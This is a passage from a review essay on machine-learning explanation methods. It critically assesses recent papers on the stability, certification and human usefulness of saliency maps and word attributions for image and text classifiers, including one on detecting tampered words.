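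The method is attractive mainly because it raised accuracy along with stability, so a hospital would not have to accept worse diagnoses to get steadier maps. But the ordinary ResNet-50 it was compared with did much worse than the ordinary network Bhusal and colleagues trained, which reached 96 percent on the same image collection. Part of the gain may therefore come from a poorly chosen learning rate in the ordinary ResNet-50, and a hospital that already tunes its learning rate might gain less. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained every network from scratch and leave pretrained transformers and larger datasets to future work. They compared the methods on accuracy, stability and computation but did not test whether the maps were faithful or helped anyone, so for now this is a way to get stability with less computation.

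### Attention maps

In each attention layer of a vision transformer, every image patch gets a set of weights that determine how much information it takes from each of the others. A function called softmax makes these weights positive and ensures they add up to 1. Some saliency methods display the weights directly. Sarpong and Commey consider attention at best a partial attribution, because it captures what the model attends to but not why that matters for the prediction.

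A larger learning rate does not reliably make attention maps more stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues trace the problem to entropy, which measures how evenly a layer spreads its attention:

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the weight on patch $i$, and $H$ is highest when all the weights are equal. They prove that the higher a layer's lowest attainable entropy is, the less an attacker can move its weights. If a layer can put all its weight on one of 196 patches, an attacker might move that weight to another patch, a change of length $\sqrt{2}$. An attacker can't change the weights of a layer that must give every patch 1/196, but its map doesn't distinguish between patches. A guarantee that relies on high entropy therefore makes the map less informative. Larger learning rates tend to increase the norms of the matrices that produce the attention weights, which lowers the attainable entropy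 and can make attention maps less stable.

To check this explanation, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with kernelised attention, which puts the layer's inputs through an ordinary activation function and does not force the weights to add up to 1. With GELU, a common activation function, larger learning rates then made the attention maps more stable. The result depended heavily on the choice of activation function, and they present it as a test of their theory, not a finished method. Changing the attention layers also prevents reuse of a pretrained transformer's weights. For a hospital with a vision transformer, evidence that the model's gradient maps are stable doesn't show that its attention maps are stable too.

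### Steadier highlights for text

In text, the edits that might disturb an attribution are often ordinary ones, such as typos. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how such edits changed the attributions of six language models that classified film reviews and news articles, in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They scored each word by removing it and recording how far the model's confidence fell. They then misspelled, deleted, shuffled or replaced words, or translated the text into German and back, and scored the words again.

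The flip rate is how often the highest-scored word changed. Top-5 overlap is the number of words in both top-five lists divided by the number in at least one.

| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% | 0.60 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 14.7% | 0.85 |
| Llama 8B | 8 billion | 15.0% | 0.85 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 11.9% | 0.87 |
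| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 8.3% | 0.89 |

This overlap is stricter than the top-k intersection used for images. Two lists that share four of their five words score 4/6, or 0.67. BERT's 0.62 therefore corresponds to about 3.8 shared words (an intersection of about 76 percent), and Llama 70B's 0.89 to about 4.7 (about 94 percent). BERT and RoBERTa kept the same label after at least 99 percent of the edits, so their highlighted words often changed without a change in the label.

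The difference between small and large models may be partly an artefact of the scoring. When words tie for the highest score, Zhang and colleagues choose the leftmost. If a large model is so confident that removing any single word makes no measurable difference, every word scores zero and the first word counts as the most important, both before and after the edit. They do not report how often this happened. Their formula also compares the positions of the top words instead of the words themselves, so deleting an earlier word could count as a flip even if the same word stayed on top. This might explain part of the 83 percent flip rate for BERT and RoBERTa after word deletions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a model's design from that of its size.

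Zhang and colleagues did not test the steadier highlights on users. Their closest evidence is a report that auditors of personnel and financial-compliance systems objected when correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag. This suggests that instability can make an explanation unacceptable to the people who have to read it, but it does not show that steadier highlights help auditors catch more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model can be "stably misleading". Their most stable option, explaining Llama 70B, costs 636 times as much as running BERT.

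### A certificate for finding altered words

The certificate that Wang and Jia offer investigators looking for tampering is closer to what a reader needs. It applies to models that classify a message by a vote over random subsets of its words. If each subset keeps $k$ of the $d$ words, the score of word $i$ for the winning label $\hat y$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(\text{a subset votes for } \hat y \;\big|\; \text{it contains word } i\big)$$

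Suppose a message has 50 words, each subset keeps 10, and the vote is 58 percent "harmful" to 42 percent "harmless", whichever words the subsets contain. If an attacker replaces one word, only the 20 percent of subsets that contain it can change their vote. The other subsets still give "harmless" $0.8 \times 42 = 33.6$ percentage points, so "harmless" needs more than 16.4 of the remaining 20 points to win. This means more than 82 percent of the subsets with the new word must vote "harmless". Among the subsets that contain any other given word, only 9/49 also contain the new word, so their "harmless" share can rise to at most about 53 percent. The attacker therefore cannot change the label without giving the new word the highest score.

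The general theorem gives the largest $r$ such that, if an attacker changes at most $T$ words and thereby changes the label, at least $r$ of those words will be among the $e$ highest-scored. The guarantee gets stronger as the explanation lists more words and weaker as the attacker changes more.

In tests on film reviews with planted trigger words, the new method's five highest-scored words included 89 percent of the triggers on average, compared with 49 percent for Shapley values. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Wang and Jia computed the Shapley values for the underlying classifier rather than for the vote, which would have taken far more computation. Their own scores reuse existing votes and add only about 0.03 seconds.

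However, the theorem calculates $r$ from the votes on the original message, so an investigator who has only the altered message cannot calculate it. A company can use the theorem to estimate in advance how detectable attacks on its usual messages would be, but not to certify the explanation of one suspicious message. The reader must also know that something is wrong, because the five highest-scored words look much the same in an untouched message. An experiment could measure whether people who see these words find the tampering more often. It would be easier to design than most because the right answer is known.

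### Certifying that marked features do not matter

An engineer worried about watermarks on X-rays wants to know that they have no effect on the diagnosis. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, train models for this purpose using images on which people or software have marked the irrelevant parts. Let $m$ be 1 for each marked pixel and 0 for the rest. An older method, "right for the right reasons", penalises the gradient on the marked pixels, but only at the training image itself, so the model can still respond strongly to a slightly different watermark. The new objective penalises the largest such gradient for any change $\xi$ to the marked pixels within a limit $\epsilon$:

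$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\|m \odot \nabla f(x + m \odot \xi)\big\|$$

The exact maximum is too hard to compute for complex networks. One version of the method estimates it by random sampling and another by an attack, and both can miss the worst case. The third, Cert-R4, computes a range for each neuron, and then for each gradient, that always contains its true values as the marked pixels vary. These ranges may be much too wide.

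If the gradient on the marked pixels can never exceed $\delta^*$, the mean value theorem gives

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta^*\,\|x' - x\|$$

for any $x'$ within the limit that differs from $x$ only in those pixels. With $\delta^* = 0.05$ and a change of length 4 to the watermark, the model's output can move by at most 0.2. (Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound, and wrongly assume on the way that a limit on the gradient also limits the curvature.)

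The published formula for Cert-R4 doesn't quite match this objective, because it measures how far the gradient can move from its value at $x$ rather than how large it can be. A linear model that relied entirely on the watermark would get no penalty under this formula, because its gradient never changes. The same ranges also give a bound on the gradient's size, so a certificate for the engineer should use that bound instead.

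The tests measured each model's accuracy on the group of images it handled worst, which is a good way to expose shortcuts. In the two decoy collections, a corner patch indicates the label during training but not in the test. In the photographs of real skin lesions, about half of the benign cases have coloured patches.

| Images | Ordinary training | Right for the right reasons | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
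| Decoy digits | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| Decoy skin lesions | 48.4% | 68.3% | 78.1% |
| Real skin lesions | 51.7% | 63.0% | 71.5% |
| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% |

These are substantial improvements in what the models do as well as in how their maps look. On the real skin lesions, though, the random-sampling version reached 78.2 percent without a certificate. The older method had far narrower certified gradient ranges there than Cert-R4 but lower accuracy, which Ghitu and colleagues attribute to its insensitivity to every part of the image. A model that has learned little can therefore still have a tight certificate.

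The new methods worked well with marks on only 20 percent of the training images, so the annotation need not be exhaustive. Oversized marks did the most damage because they also covered relevant features, while undersized ones did little harm. Ghitu and colleagues report certified results only for fairly small networks. They also acknowledge that when training suppresses one of a model's several shortcuts, the model may rely more on the others.

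Of the guarantees considered here, this one comes closest to answering a reader's question, because the engineer doesn't have to interpret any highlights. But someone has to suspect the watermark first. A saliency map could help an engineer find a suspicious feature, and a bound like this could then confirm that a retrained model ignores it. The bound would be much less useful to the clinician choosing a biopsy site, who needs to know what is relevant.

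### Guiding the map during adversarial training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine adversarial training with guidance about where the map should be bright. Their method, EGAT, minimises

$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{egl}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error. The second penalises changes in the output and the Grad-CAM map when an attacker perturbs the image. The third penalises differences between the map and a guide. The last applies similar requirements to blends of two training images and favours maps with few highlights.

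People could draw the guides, but this is expensive, so the default guide is a greyscale copy of the image. The training therefore rewards the network for highlighting whatever is bright. In a photograph of a dark wolf on snow, it rewards highlighting the snow, which is the shortcut that people in the experiment by Colin and colleagues had to discover. The method of Singh and colleagues carries the same risk because it also trains the map to resemble the image.

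EGAT was much more robust than the seven other methods tested. On one collection of photographs, it classified 55.7 percent of attacked images correctly, while none of the others reached 8 percent. But nearly all of the improvement came from the adversarial term. When Chen and colleagues removed the guide, accuracy under attack changed by no more than about 3 points on seven of the eight collections and rose by 7 points on the other.

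The guide had a mixed effect on faithfulness. With the guide, deleting the highlighted region reduced the model's confidence more on four collections and less on the other four. Keeping only the highlighted region preserved confidence better on two collections and worse on six. Chen and colleagues emphasise two collections where deletion had a much larger effect with the guide, but the results across all eight give little evidence that the guide made the maps more faithful. Their theory does not resolve whether it did, because it treats the map as the model's gradient, while the method uses Grad-CAM.

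Replacing the greyscale guides with human ones raised accuracy by 2, 6 and 10 points on photographs from three unfamiliar collections. This suggests that human knowledge of what matters can improve the model. But a hospital would need radiologists to mark many scans, and the maps would then match radiologists' expectations partly because training rewarded the match. A radiologist who took the match as evidence of sound reasoning could be wrong. Chen and colleagues judged the maps by automated scores and a few examples. A further study could put shortcuts outside the marked areas and test whether the model uses them, or test whether radiologists with these maps get better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

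### Axioms tested on people

Mathematicians choose attribution methods partly by the axioms the methods satisfy, such as completeness (the scores add up to the change in output) or symmetry (features that contribute equally get equal scores). Sarpong and Commey propose finding out which axioms people endorse and whether a method that satisfies those axioms is more useful. They count Lipschitz stability among the axioms, so the results would be direct evidence on whether robustness matters to people who read saliency maps.

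Closing the first part of the gap requires data on how people choose between explanations that satisfy different axioms. For instance, they could choose between one that stays the same for two similar images and one that changes because the model relies on different features in each. Asking them whether an explanation should be stable would reveal little, since almost everyone would say yes. Clinicians and engineers might well make different choices.

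The second part requires measuring how well people perform with methods that satisfy different axioms. Colin and colleagues' results give a first hint. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and the plain gradient does not, but Integrated Gradients was more useful only for the huskies and wolves, and was slightly less useful for the leaves and foxes. Two methods are too few to test an axiom, especially as they differ in other ways. A better experiment would change one method so that it breaks a single axiom and keep everything else the same.

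This would be difficult for completeness, because software usually rescales the scores before it colours a saliency map. Doubling every score therefore breaks completeness without changing the picture, so readers could benefit from completeness only if they also saw the numbers. But a reader who sees maps for several similar images can notice when stability fails.

Sarpong and Commey also offer a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. It includes the baseline, the way the software displays the scores, and at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. None of the items requires evidence from people. Adding one that does would be an easy way to start collecting the data their proposal needs.

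### Maps that answer the reader's question

A reader may want to know why a model predicted "husky", or why it predicted "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". An ordinary saliency map addresses only the first question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies maps by whether they explain one answer or compare two, and by whether the answers are single classes or groups, such as all dogs.

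To compare classes $A$ and $B$, one applies an existing attribution method to the difference between their scores, $f_A - f_B$. For the plain gradient, the result is

$$\nabla f_A(x) - \nabla f_B(x)$$

Suppose a pixel on a fox's ear has a gradient of 0.8 for "kit fox" and 0.7 for "red fox", and a pixel on its muzzle has gradients of 0.3 and 0. The ordinary map for "kit fox" is brighter at the ear than at the muzzle. The comparative map gives the ear 0.1 and the muzzle 0.3, so it highlights the part that distinguishes the two species. This could help with the fox task, where Colin and colleagues suspected that maps failed because the highlighted regions looked so similar for both classes. But it would not reveal which feature of the muzzle the model uses.

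Elisha and colleagues propose four measures of faithfulness for such maps. One blacks out the pixels that most favour $B$ over $A$, a tenth of the image at a time, and records how much the model's output shifts toward $A$ over $B$. They tested ten methods on four networks. Scores were higher for groups than for single classes, and the hardest question was why the model chose one class over all the others in its group. They adapted every method to the question before testing it, so the results rank the methods but do not show how much the adaptation helped.

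The comparative maps were tested only on models, and their usefulness for specific tasks was left to future work. That work would first need a record of what readers of the maps ask. A clinician might want to know why a model called a shadow a tumour and not an infection, but this would need checking with clinicians. The work would then need an experiment that gives people either ordinary or comparative maps for the same question and measures how well people predict the model's answer. The fox task would suit this because ordinary maps gave no benefit there, so any improvement would be easy to attribute to the comparative maps.

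Comparative maps may be harder to keep stable. If a small change to the image can shift each class's map by at most $c$, it can shift their difference by up to $2c$. The difference may also be much fainter than either map, because whatever the two classes share cancels out, so a shift of the same size would distort it more. Anani and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel certificate works with any attribution method and could cover these maps, but it might certify fewer pixels. A hospital might then have to choose between a well-certified map that does not show what the clinician needs to know and a less stable one that does.
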